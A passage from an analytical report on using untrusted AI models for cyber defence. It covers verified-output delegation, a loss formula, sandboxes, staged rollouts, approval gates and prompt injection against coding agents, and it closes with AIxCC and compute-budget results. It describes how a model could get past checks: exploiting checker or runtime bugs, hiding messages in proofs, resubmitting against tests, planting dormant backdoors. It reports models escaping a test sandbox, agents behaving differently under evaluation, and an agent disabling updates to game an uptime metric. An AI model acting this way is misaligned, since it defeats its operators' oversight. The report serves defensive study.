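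The fuzzers also found that lean-zip's archive reader could crash by trying to allocate more memory than the machine had. Nobody had proved anything about that part of the code.

Neither bug shows that a theorem was false. Lean's theorems are about mathematical functions, and a real computer behaves like those functions only if the runtime, among other things, works correctly. The clean result for the verified code is good evidence that proofs prevent memory errors in practice. But people who install a compression library run all of it, including the runtime, and an attacker can target whichever part is weakest.

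The runtime bug was an accident, but an untrusted model could exploit such a bug deliberately by writing a program that triggers it and attaching a valid proof. The checker would accept the proof because a working runtime is one of the proof's assumptions. The subversion-resistance argument therefore fails wherever the model can exploit a flaw in the trusted base that its operators haven't found.

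Engineers can reduce how much they have to trust by proving that more of the underlying layers are correct. Researchers have done this for seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. They still have to trust the hardware and the specification, but that is much less than trusting a whole ordinary system.

### Releasing only what passes a check

Some researchers have proposed building this kind of check into how people use very powerful AI. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles, AIs that affect the world only by answering questions. The paper covers physical isolation, how to choose safe questions and the danger that the AI will manipulate the people who talk to it. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

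One danger of an untrusted model is that its answers can mislead the people who read them. A proof checker can't be persuaded, because it tests only whether a proof is valid. If the model could return only proofs of statements its operators had chosen, it would have far fewer ways to influence anyone, although it might exploit a bug in the checker or hide a message in a proof that somebody later reads. The operators would also have to prevent side effects while the model worked.

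The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, began with a more ambitious plan to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with guarantees. For a power grid, for example, people and AI would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of acceptable risk, such as a limit on how much a controller could raise the probability of a blackout. An AI would then design a controller and produce a certificate that it meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" would check the certificate before the controller could run.

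A grid controller is harder to check than a sorting program. A proof about the controller applies to a mathematical model of the grid, and the real grid may do something the model leaves out. People would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

ARIA has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the workflow. Ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million into general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Dalrymple suggested that an early demonstration could be a formally verified firewall protecting the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

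Nora Ammann later took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis from May 2026, she writes that the programme also changed because countries had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper any time soon. It now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), Ammann announced £20 million for teams that use AI to produce verified software. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent group attacks the results of each sprint.

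ARIA originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. It no longer focuses on that, and instead funds the use of AI to build software that is harder for other people's AI to attack.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that no AI output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world. He reasoned that an AI worth using for a very important task would know things that people don't, and its plans would work through a world that people only partly understand. People therefore couldn't foresee all the consequences of a plan by inspecting it. If they could, he argued, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that area.

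With verified software, it seems people can safely use results they could never have produced. Nobody has to follow a proof of several million lines if a small program can check it. People still have to understand the specification, which may be much shorter than the proof. Programs are better suited to proof than plans for the world are, because a program's instructions have exact meanings and a proof can cover every input.

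Verified software could also be important. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA that built verified flight-control software expert attackers could not break. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, reports in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month. The company argues that defenders will lose if they have to keep finding bugs one at a time, and that proofs can eliminate whole classes of them.

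Yudkowsky set a higher bar, however. He meant an output powerful enough to stop anyone from building an AI that kills everybody. Secure software would make it harder for a hostile AI to break into computers or copy itself onto them, but it would not stop another company from building one or stop an AI from persuading people to help it. Software hardening is therefore only a partial counterexample to his full claim. It is a better answer to people who apply his objection to all defensive work, since a defence can be well worth having even if it does not meet his bar.

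Another obstacle is the amount of work proofs take, though AI is reducing it. According to Ammann, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates from limited data that the effort grows with the square of a program's length. Linux is about 4,000 times as long as seL4, so by that estimate verifying it would take about 16 million times as much work. In a 2025 benchmark that Ammann cites, AI models already produced verified code for 82% of tasks in one proof language, but only 27% in another.

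Even if proofs become easier to produce, someone still has to specify what the software should do. A compression function can be specified in a few lines, but a web browser has to handle countless kinds of page and interact with people and other systems. A complete specification for a browser might be too long for anyone to check carefully, and Yudkowsky's objection would then apply to the specification.

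## When a task needs so much access that checking the result is not enough

A model could write a valid proof and, in the same session, copy a company's passwords to someone else's server. So whether checking the result can replace trusting the model depends on everything the model can access while it works, as well as on the task itself.

### Four conditions

Verified-output delegation works if:

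1. every lasting effect of the model's work either passes through the checked result or is something the operators can undo;
2. the checker rarely passes a harmful result;
3. the property it checks covers the harms that matter; and
4. checking costs less than doing the work.

Operators have to undo an effect before it does serious harm. They can restore a deleted file from a backup if the model couldn't also delete the backup. They can't make someone forget a secret, and restarting a hospital's servers doesn't undo any harm caused while they were down.

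The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide co-written with cybersecurity agencies in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, gives an example of an effect that checking the result would miss. A company lets an agent change files on all its machines so that the agent can install updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it installs the patch and deletes the logs. A check of the patch would find it correctly installed. Investigators would need the deleted logs to find out what else the insider had done.

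A checker is less reliable against a model that is trying to get past it. Suppose some tests miss 5% of harmful patches. If a model can submit twenty different harmful patches, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the model can run the tests privately, it can discard the patches that fail and submit only one that passes. Operators can limit the number of attempts and hide some of the tests, but they can't treat every failure as a sign of malice, because patches written in good faith also fail.

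A reliable check doesn't help if it measures the wrong property. In another example from the guide, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running disables security updates because they require restarts. A checker that measured only uptime would give this agent a perfect score.

Two cryptographic results show how much the difficulty of checking can vary. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a message-signing scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to check. It runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures.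 The AES attack speeds up a calculation that is still impractical, so nobody can check it by running it to the end. A Lean proof can help, but experts still have to check that the theorem matches the intended claim.

The AES run cost about $100,000 in model fees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Researchers who weren't cryptographers then spent several hundred hours checking the results. At $200 an hour, 500 hours of checking would cost as much as the run. Operators should compare the cost of checking with what the same result would cost from someone they trust. By that standard the checking was cheap, because people had studied AES for more than twenty years without finding this attack.

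### Adding up the losses

A simple formula shows when a better checker is worth having:

```
expected loss = p × (m × H_out + r × H_side)
```

Here *p* is the chance that the model acts against its operators on a given job. If it does, *m* is the chance that a harmful result passes the check, and *r* is the chance of a harmful side effect that nobody blocks or undoes. *H_out* is the loss from the harmful result, and *H_side* is the loss from the side effect.

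These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Let *p* be 1%, *m* 5%, *H_out* $1 million and *H_side* $10 million. In a sealed job, where the model works in a good sandbox with no network connection, *r* might be 0.1%, so the expected loss is 1% × ($50,000 + $10,000), or $600. In a connected job, where the model has internet access and credentials for live servers, *r* might be 20%, so the expected loss is 1% × ($50,000 + $2,000,000), or $20,500.

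| Change | Sealed job | Connected job |
|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | $20,500 |
| A perfect checker (*m* = 0) | $100 | $20,000 |
| A model half as likely to act against its operators | $300 | $10,250 |
| Side effects a tenth as likely | $510 | $2,500 |

A perfect checker removes five-sixths of the expected loss from the sealed job, but only about 2% from the connected one. With these numbers, side effects become the larger part of the loss once *r* passes 0.5%. If the operators of the connected job can't reduce *r* but want to cut the expected loss to $600, they have to trust the model to act against them less than once in 3,400 jobs.

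The danger is less steady than the formula suggests. A company may give a thousand jobs to copies of the same model, and whatever turns one copy against the company could turn many at once. A model that meant harm could also wait for a job with unusually wide access, so *r* should describe the worst job it might get rather than the average one.

A sandbox's *r* is also easy to underestimate. In a statement of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment, in part by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

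Leaving the work undone also leads to losses. In a letter reported in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), AI companies and others argued that defenders have a limited time to use AI to fix weaknesses built up over years. Their point about delay is reasonable, although the AI companies sell the models that would do this work. If an unrepaired flaw would cost a company $5,000 on average, the sealed job is well worth doing because its expected loss is $600, but the connected job is not, because its expected loss is $20,500.

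### Which tasks meet the conditions

The table applies the four conditions to the defensive tasks from the start of the report, assuming that operators take the obvious precautions.

| Task | Can operators check or undo every lasting effect? | Does the checker catch harmful results? | Does the check cover the harms that matter? | Is checking cheaper than the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code for flaws | Yes, in a sealed sandbox | It catches false alarms | No, it can't reveal flaws the model left out | Often not |
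| Finding an input that crashes a program | Yes, in a sealed sandbox | Yes, by running the input | Yes, apart from leaks | Yes, by a long way |
| Writing a patch | Yes, on a copy of the code | Partly | Partly, because tests cover only some behaviour | Usually |
| Proving a program correct | Yes, in a sealed sandbox | Yes, unless the checker has a bug | Only what the specification covers | Yes, once someone has written the specification |
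| Watching a network for intruders | Mostly, if the agent can only read | It catches false alarms | No, it can't reveal intruders the model ignored | Sometimes |
| Responding to a live intrusion | No | Rarely in time | Partly | Often not |
| Installing updates on live servers | Only some of them | It catches obvious failures | No, a hidden way in can go unnoticed | Usually |
| Designing a vaccine candidate | Yes, if only the design leaves the sandbox | Yes, but slowly | Yes, if the tests cover safety as well as protection | No |

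Finding a crashing input is the most suitable task for an untrusted model. It needs a lot of computing power, but the model can do all of it in a sealed sandbox. A large compute budget therefore hinders checking much less than internet access or write access to production systems does.

When a model reports no flaws, operators have nothing to check, so they can't tell whether it searched thoroughly and found none or found one and withheld it. They could plant known flaws and see whether the model reports them, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in their guide that agents may behave differently during evaluation. It is safer to use the flaws the model reports but never treat an empty report as evidence that the code is sound.

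The vaccine candidate fails the condition on cost, because testing it in the laboratory and in trials costs far more than designing it. But a responsible company would test a human scientist's design just as carefully, so distrusting the model adds little to the cost of testing, and delegating the design can still make sense.

Intrusion response and updates on live servers are the hardest cases, because the model's actions affect real users before anyone can inspect them. Operators can sometimes avoid this problem by having the model prepare an action without giving it the permissions to carry it out.

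### Let a fixed program apply the result

The model can propose a change and leave an ordinary program to make it. For a patch, the model would submit the changed lines, and a pipeline with no language model would build, test and install the new version. The five-country guide recommends a similar separation between "Reader" and "Actuator" agents. An installer that can only install approved packages couldn't have deleted the firewall logs, whatever the insider asked for.

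The pipeline then becomes part of the trusted base, and a model may be able to exploit it. If a patch changed the build script as well as the source code, the pipeline would run the model's commands with its own credentials, making it a confused deputy much like Tymshare's compiler. To prevent this, the pipeline could accept changes only to named source files and run the build in a separate sandbox without credentials.

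Replacing the pipeline with a second agent brings back much of the problem. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* treats any channel between two agents as running both ways, because an agent that receives a task can influence the sender through its answer. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve somebody else's access. So a model that can only make proposals may have a lot of authority if another model reads them and decides what to do.

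A fixed program also works badly when each step depends on the last. An engineer repairing a server might change a setting, see what happens, and then try something nobody had planned. The model can't do that if the pipeline accepts only a few kinds of change, but a pipeline that accepts any change practically gives the model a shell on the live server.

### Work on a copy

A model can also experiment on a copy of the system. It can delete files, restart services and try ten repairs there, and afterwards the operators take the repair they want and discard the copy. This makes most side effects harmless without restricting the model much, so it suits patching well.

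The copy has to be separate from the original in both access and data. If it contains a working password for the real database, the model can use that password to damage the real database. If it contains customer records, a leak from the copy is as bad as a leak from the original. Operators can substitute invented records, but the flaw they want to repair may depend on something unusual in the real ones.

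Copies also miss problems that appear only with real traffic or when a server works with others that weren't copied. They are of limited use against an intruder, because a model can study a copy of an infected machine to learn how the attack works, but somebody still has to remove the attacker from the original.

### Release changes in stages

A company can install a change on a few servers and watch them before deciding whether to continue or go back to the old version. In the illustration, suppose the first group is 1% of the servers, and 90% of harmful side effects show up while the change is only there. Each of those side effects then costs $100,000 instead of $10 million, and the expected loss from the connected job falls from $20,500 to $2,680. Side effects that stay hidden until the change has reached every server account for $2,000 of the remaining loss.

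A malicious model would aim for harm that a staged rollout misses. It could leave a hidden way into each server and not use it for months, so the first servers would look healthy. A staged rollout also can't recall leaked data. Undoing a security patch reopens the flaw, which attackers may have learned about from the patch, and rolling back a change can do damage of its own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises companies to require human approval before an AI system restores a system or rolls back data.

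Working in stages takes time that defenders of important systems often don't have. The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026) reports that Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security told Reuters that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. The US National Security Agency had a network outage that month. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to patches for a flaw discovered using AI. He said that some systems weren't coming back as expected after upgrades. The agency itself described a temporary problem during routine maintenance. Even an honest model with permission to install patches could cause an outage like this.

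Most patches can probably wait for a staged release, because attackers exploit so few disclosed flaws. But it is hard to know in time which ones they will exploit.

### Approve each action

Operators can check each action before it happens. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* describes a system that hides risky tools until the agent has authorization. The system grades tools by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Reading a file is low risk, moving one is medium, and deleting one or sending an email is high. The authorization has to come from a trusted source, such as a user confirming the recipient of an email.

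In the paper's tests, this stopped injected instructions from triggering high-risk tools that the user hadn't authorized, and agents still completed their tasks. It failed when the injected text could forge an authorization. It also doesn't stop a model from misusing a tool after getting proper approval, and it can miss dangerous combinations of tools because it grades each one separately.

People can approve the most serious actions themselves. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the five-country guide recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting systems, opening outgoing network connections and deleting critical records. Requiring approval for a short list of actions is probably better than requiring it for everything, given how readily the users of Anthropic's coding tool approved its requests. But the person approving has to understand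 the action. A request to delete a file called `cache_old` may look fine to an engineer who doesn't know that another program depends on the file.

During a live intrusion, there may be no time to wait for approval. If an attacker can copy a customer database in five minutes and the engineer on call takes ten to respond, the attacker can finish before the engineer approves any action. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests limiting autonomous actions to ones that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". A company might let an agent disconnect up to five employees' laptops a day, for half an hour each, and give it no access to servers. If the harness enforces those limits, the most harm the agent can do in a day by disconnecting laptops is to interrupt five people's work for half an hour each.

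That would help with an infected laptop, but not much with an attacker who had already reached the payment servers, where the only effective response might be to shut them down. If the agent has permission to do that, an attacker who can write misleading text into the logs may be able to make it shut down healthy servers, causing an outage without any further hacking. The company therefore has to either accept slow approvals or rely on the agent's judgement.

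### Correct results that are dangerous to leak

A file that crashes an unpatched program can be exactly what the operators asked for and still do great harm if an attacker gets it. A better checker doesn't reduce this risk, because it confirms that the file works, and the file is dangerous only if it works. In the loss formula, this kind of leak belongs under *H_side*, with *r* as the chance that the file leaks.

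Checking can make a leak worse, because a confirmed crash file is much closer to a usable attack than a list of suspicions that a thief would still have to test. Secrecy also makes checking harder. The easy way to confirm the HAWK attack was to send the code to anyone who wanted to run it, but nobody should do that with an unrepaired flaw in a popular browser. Fewer people can therefore check such a flaw, and they need secure machines to do so.

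An agent can produce a dangerous result without changing anything. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a company that gives a model its network plans, account permissions and lists of known flaws. The model works out how an attacker could combine several minor weaknesses to move through the network. The company can use the report to decide what to fix, but until it has fixed everything, an attacker could also use the report to break in.

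Weaknesses in cryptography can stay dangerous for much longer. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The remedy is to move to newer standards that rely on different mathematics, and the findings have to stay secret while everyone does so. The companies had expected their own move to take several years, and are now trying to finish it in the first half of 2027.

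Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend this research. The companies answered that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a good argument for continuing the research, but storing the results is still just as risky.

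Operators can't rely on an untrusted model to keep its findings secret, so they have to make it hard for the model to leak them. They can run the search in a sealed sandbox, send the result only to a few named people and erase the model's memory of the work. They also need to protect the harness's logs, which may contain every step of the attack.

### Are agents unfit for safety-critical defence?

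The AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks precautions like these are not enough for the most important systems. Its *Double Agents*, published by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf in July 2026, presents an attack on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. An agent asked to check a stranger's code for security problems ran the stranger's malicious program on its user's computer.

The AI Now Institute argues that better models won't fix this, because language models can't reliably separate instructions from the material they are reading. It advises against any agent that reads untrusted data and can also run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. It also rules out agents whose output goes unfiltered into an automated pipeline or informs safety-critical decisions. It argues that human approval doesn't make these agents acceptable, because people under time pressure tire of requests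 and defer to the machine. It concludes that nobody should use agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

If this is right, operators can't count on *p* being small when an attacker may have written what the agent reads. In the illustration, raising *p* from 1% to 100% raises the expected loss to $60,000 for the sealed job and $2.05 million for the connected one. Most code doesn't contain an attack, so the average loss will be lower. But an agent that routinely examines suspicious files should probably have a sandbox that would hold even if every file turned it against its user.

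The best reply comes from David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he agrees that there may never be a complete defence against prompt injection, but he recommends limiting the agent's actions in ways that don't depend on a language model. He also endorses the rule that an agent reading someone's text should have no more permissions than that person. Under that rule, an agent examining a stranger's library would work in a sandbox with no secrets and no access to the user's files.

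Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI, which sells AI security products, made a similar point in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He blamed the practice of giving one process untrusted data, the ability to run commands and access to sensitive systems, with only an AI classifier to stop misuse. Security experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) likewise think established security methods can largely control the risks from agents.

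This reply works well for crash files and formal proofs. AI Now's rule would forbid using a crash file to inform a safety-critical decision, but that decision rests on what happens when a trusted person runs the file. Even an attacker with complete control of the agent couldn't make a harmless file crash the program. AI Now's rule is much more convincing when the agent reports that a library is safe, because the library's author may have planted that conclusion.

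The reply is also weak for live intrusions, where the agent needs access to the systems it protects and has to read whatever the attacker left there. David C himself writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. For an agent that could shut down a power station, his advice and AI Now's may be the same in practice.

Official guidance is cautious but doesn't go as far as AI Now. The five-country guide says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. Two months later, in its statement about the OpenAI test, the Australian Signals Directorate still thought agents could greatly strengthen defenders. It advised organisations to give agents more autonomy only as the evidence for their safety improves. For the connected job, that evidence would have to cover the model itself as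 well as its results.

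## Competitions and benchmarks: how much compute and access the work takes

In August 2025 DARPA announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the final, the systems had plenty of computing power but almost no internet access and no contact with live servers.

### The final

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. Each had built a system that combined language models with ordinary security tools such as fuzzers. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which competitors and organisers helped write. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

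The organisers sent each system either a whole codebase or a recent change to one. The system could send back inputs that crashed the program, patches, verdicts on bug reports from other tools, and bundles linking these together. A patch earned up to six points and a crashing input up to two. Late answers earned less. Inaccuracy also lowered the score, so a system that was right only 40% of the time on a task lost 13% of its points for that task.

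*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, explains that the network was closed except for approved commercial models and build dependencies. The systems also exchanged tasks and answers with the organisers. According to *PatchIsland*, teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them.

Each system had shell access, a large compute budget, and network access limited to a very short allowlist, but it could not write to anything people relied on. A patch was a list of changed lines, which the organisers tested on their own copy of the code and later reviewed by hand. This is close to a pure case of verified-output delegation. The main remaining channel was the connection to the model providers, who could see any code the systems sent them. That was harmless for open-source code, but a company with private code would have to trust the provider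 or run its own model.

### What the systems found

The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws, 12 of which the systems had patched.

Early reports give the result as 54 out of 70 because DARPA announced 70 planted flaws at the prize ceremony. The figure appears in the slides of the competition's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The competition's administrator then reviewed the count and reduced the number of planted flaws to 63, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. DARPA's corrected article also says teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but the 43 flaws they patched were 68% of all those planted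 and 80% of those they found.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Carney's slides define this as the cost of one success, which could be a crashing input, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure is too high for a single user, since the teams often repeated each other's work. The winning team spent about $3,300 per correct patch, including the cost of finding the flaws.

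Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary fuzzing without a language model. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in 8,906 CPU-hours (a CPU-hour is one processor core running for an hour). It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, partly because the Java programs' inputs had to follow more complicated rules. The comparison favors fuzzing, because they ran it only on test programs that could reach a planted flaw.

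A fuzzer has no aims of its own and doesn't follow instructions hidden in the code, so operators can let it use thousands of CPU-hours and then give a model only the flaws the fuzzer is likely to miss. The competition systems found 22 planted flaws that fuzzing had missed. Fifteen of those were in tasks where the system knew which code had recently changed, so a model could read the change and work out an input to exploit the flaw.

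### From the semifinal to the final

The organisers relaxed the semifinal's tight sandbox for the final. Each team got its own budget and managed its own cloud machines, though the network stayed closed.

The organisers also changed the scoring. In the semifinal, a system had to produce its own crashing input to get credit for a patch, which penalised systems that were good at fixing bugs but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested patches against crashing inputs from every team. They switched to software already set up for Google's fuzzing service, because adapting to each project separately had taken a lot of engineering. Three unscored practice rounds let teams fix problems before the final.

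In the semifinal, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, taking an average of two hours per patch. In the final, the average was 45 minutes. The looser sandbox was one of several changes that could have contributed to this improvement. Models had also improved, the tasks were different, and Trail of Bits (2025) reports that each finalist had received $2 million to spend on another year of development. Nobody ran the final's systems under the semifinal's restrictions, so the sandbox's effect is unknown.

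### What the teams spent

No team used up either of its budgets. In the table, each team's number of correct patches is its number of scored patches multiplied by its accuracy.

| Team | Score | Cloud computing | Language models | Flaws found | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $73,900 | $29,400 | 43 | 31 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $18,500 | $21,100 | 28 | 19 |
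| Theori | 210.7 | $20,300 | $11,500 | 34 | 20 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $63,200 | $12,200 | 28 | 14 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $54,900 | $2,900 | 28 | 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $38,700 | $1,100 | 41 | 3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,100 | $600 | 1 | 1 |

Teams' spending on language models closely tracked their final ranking, but their spending on cloud computing did not. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner while spending only $1,100 on models. It relied on fuzzing and program analysis, and used models for smaller jobs such as suggesting starting inputs. It lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission software.

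Trail of Bits came second with a quarter of the winner's cloud spending, but it may have spent less partly because its system stalled partway through the final, as Theori's did. The likely cause was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, whose compiled test programs took up about a terabyte of disk space. An engineer might have fixed a full disk in minutes, but the rules didn't allow anyone to step in. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability, so the ranking is a poor guide to the quality of each team's methods.

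### What more compute buys in 2026

The finalists used models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Newer models make much better use of a large compute budget, which researchers usually measure in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate on hacking exercises by about the same amount. Models could solve about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger limit cost about $10 on average. By July, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models with a budget of 2.5 million tokens could complete tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, succeeding 80% of the time. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that task length to about 14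 hours at the same success rate.

The clearest recent evidence on finding flaws comes from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, in which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents twelve compiled parts of Windows without the source code. Each agent could write three million tokens per part. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 51 flaws in the first million tokens per part, 22 in the second and 43 in the third, at an average cost of $37 per flaw. Across all the experiments, agents found 146 flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one they had studied.

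The agents did this without internet access. Some tried to reach outside sites, including Microsoft's page of security advisories, and the sandbox blocked them. The tools inside the sandbox made a big difference. One was a disassembler, which turns a compiled program back into something readable. With two million tokens per part but no disassembler, Sol found 23 flaws, half as many as it averaged with the disassembler and one million tokens per part. Removing symbols, the names that help a reader make sense of compiled code, cut its total by 37%. The researchers had downloaded the symbols beforehand, so the agents didn't need a connection to get them.

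The harness can also matter more than the budget. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in several harnesses on ten tasks. In one harness it produced a crash on every task for a total of $8.58, and in another it succeeded on half for $49.34. They ran each task only once per harness, so the exact figures could change, but the gap is very large. An operator whose agent keeps failing should probably try a better harness before giving the agent more money or permissions.

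Some defensive work barely benefits from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared hacking exercises with intrusion investigations, in which an agent searches logs to work out what an attacker did. Raising the spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per exercise increased one model's hacking success rate from 76.1% to 86.4%. Raising its limit for investigations from $2.10 to $4.20 increased its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The best investigator, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 93.9% with about an eighth as many tool calls.

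Business-logic flaws, where a program runs as written but lets someone do something they shouldn't, are also hard to find by spending more. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) gave models extra time and money to find them. The models succeeded eight times, but five of those were within the usual limits of 20 minutes and $5. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. In one run, a model tried 10,000 identification numbers and spent $13.18 without proposing any flaws.

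AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent looking for a crash can run each input and see what happens, but an agent that misreads a log gets no such signal. This is somewhat encouraging for verified-output delegation. Operators can usually run the same check themselves, so the tasks that benefit most from extra compute are often the ones where they least need to trust the model.

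### Compute as a risk

A larger budget also gives a model more opportunities to do damage. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens doubles the budget a little over four times, and on AISI's pattern each doubling raises the success rate by the same amount. But the larger budget also lets the agent take roughly twenty times as many actions. If each action carries a small, independent chance of a harmful mistake, the expected number of mistakes rises twentyfold too. A malicious model would get twenty times as many attempts to find a weakness in the sandbox.

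Team Atlanta planned to use about 1,500 processor cores in parallel on each whole-codebase task and 3,000 on each task about a recent change. Starting and stopping the machines that provide those cores requires a credential for the cloud account. A model that holds this credential can change infrastructure as well as use compute, so an ordinary program should hold it and allocate the machines instead.

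Running many agents also produces many candidate patches. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* explains that using several agents helps because software can at least check whether a patch compiles, passes the tests and stops the crash. But someone still has to choose among the patches. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* that developers usually apply one patch, while benchmarks often give credit if any of several attempts works.

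Reviewers can easily fall behind. Lacrosse's system submitted more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. Fewer than a third of Theori's 63 scored patches were correct, largely because of bursts of bad patches on a few tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran two other patching agents on the planted flaws, the model fees came to $341, and checking the patches took two person-weeks.

In the Windows study, xAI's Grok 4.7 submitted 18 reports in its first million tokens per part, and all 18 described distinct, real flaws. Of the 12 reports it submitted in its last million, only one was both valid and new. If each report took an hour to review, reviewers would have spent one hour per new flaw in the first million tokens and twelve in the last.

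Software can do most of the filtering of crash reports. Kim and colleagues replayed every report on fresh virtual machines, and 56 of the 58 they rejected never caused a crash, so nobody needed to read those 56. Identifying duplicates takes more judgement. The researchers used a language model for this and corrected some of its decisions by hand. Software can't filter patches as thoroughly. A company could reasonably let agents generate thousands of crashing inputs, but it should limit patches to the number its engineers can review properly.

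### What spending caps limit

A spending cap limits how long an agent can work and how many attempts it can make. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, the harness stopped any run that exceeded its limit and counted it as a failure. The agents had no information about the limit. Team Atlanta divided its $50,000 of model credit among five parts of its system, with $12,375 for patching and $500 for judging bug reports. It also limited how many tokens each part could use per minute, so that one part couldn't slow down the others. When the model is untrusted, limiting its speed also gives people more time to notice that something is wrong.

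But a cap does little to prevent harm that costs almost nothing to cause. At AISI's average of $10 for 50 million tokens, a step that uses 100,000 tokens costs about two cents, and that is more than enough for an agent to read a password and send it to a stranger, or delete a database. Neither a $10 cap nor a $10,000 cap would prevent this if the agent has the necessary access. In the loss formula, a cap may reduce the chance of a harmful side effect by limiting the number of attempts, but it doesn't reduce the damage when one occurs.

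Metering records how much an agent uses, which can reveal a runaway process but not what the resources were used for. Ten thousand CPU-hours of fuzzing look the same on a bill as ten thousand spent cracking stolen passwords. During the final, Team Atlanta's system failed on every task involving one Java project while still sending regular signals that it was running. Zhang and colleagues often couldn't tell why a system had failed, partly because teams had uploaded only some of their records. Operators who want to know what an agent did need records of its commands and network requests as well as its bill.

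The reported costs are also incomplete. Kassianik and colleagues' figures exclude the time analysts would spend reviewing answers, and the Windows study's figures exclude the virtual machines and the automated judge. A budget based only on model fees can therefore seem sufficient even when reviewers already have more work than they can handle.

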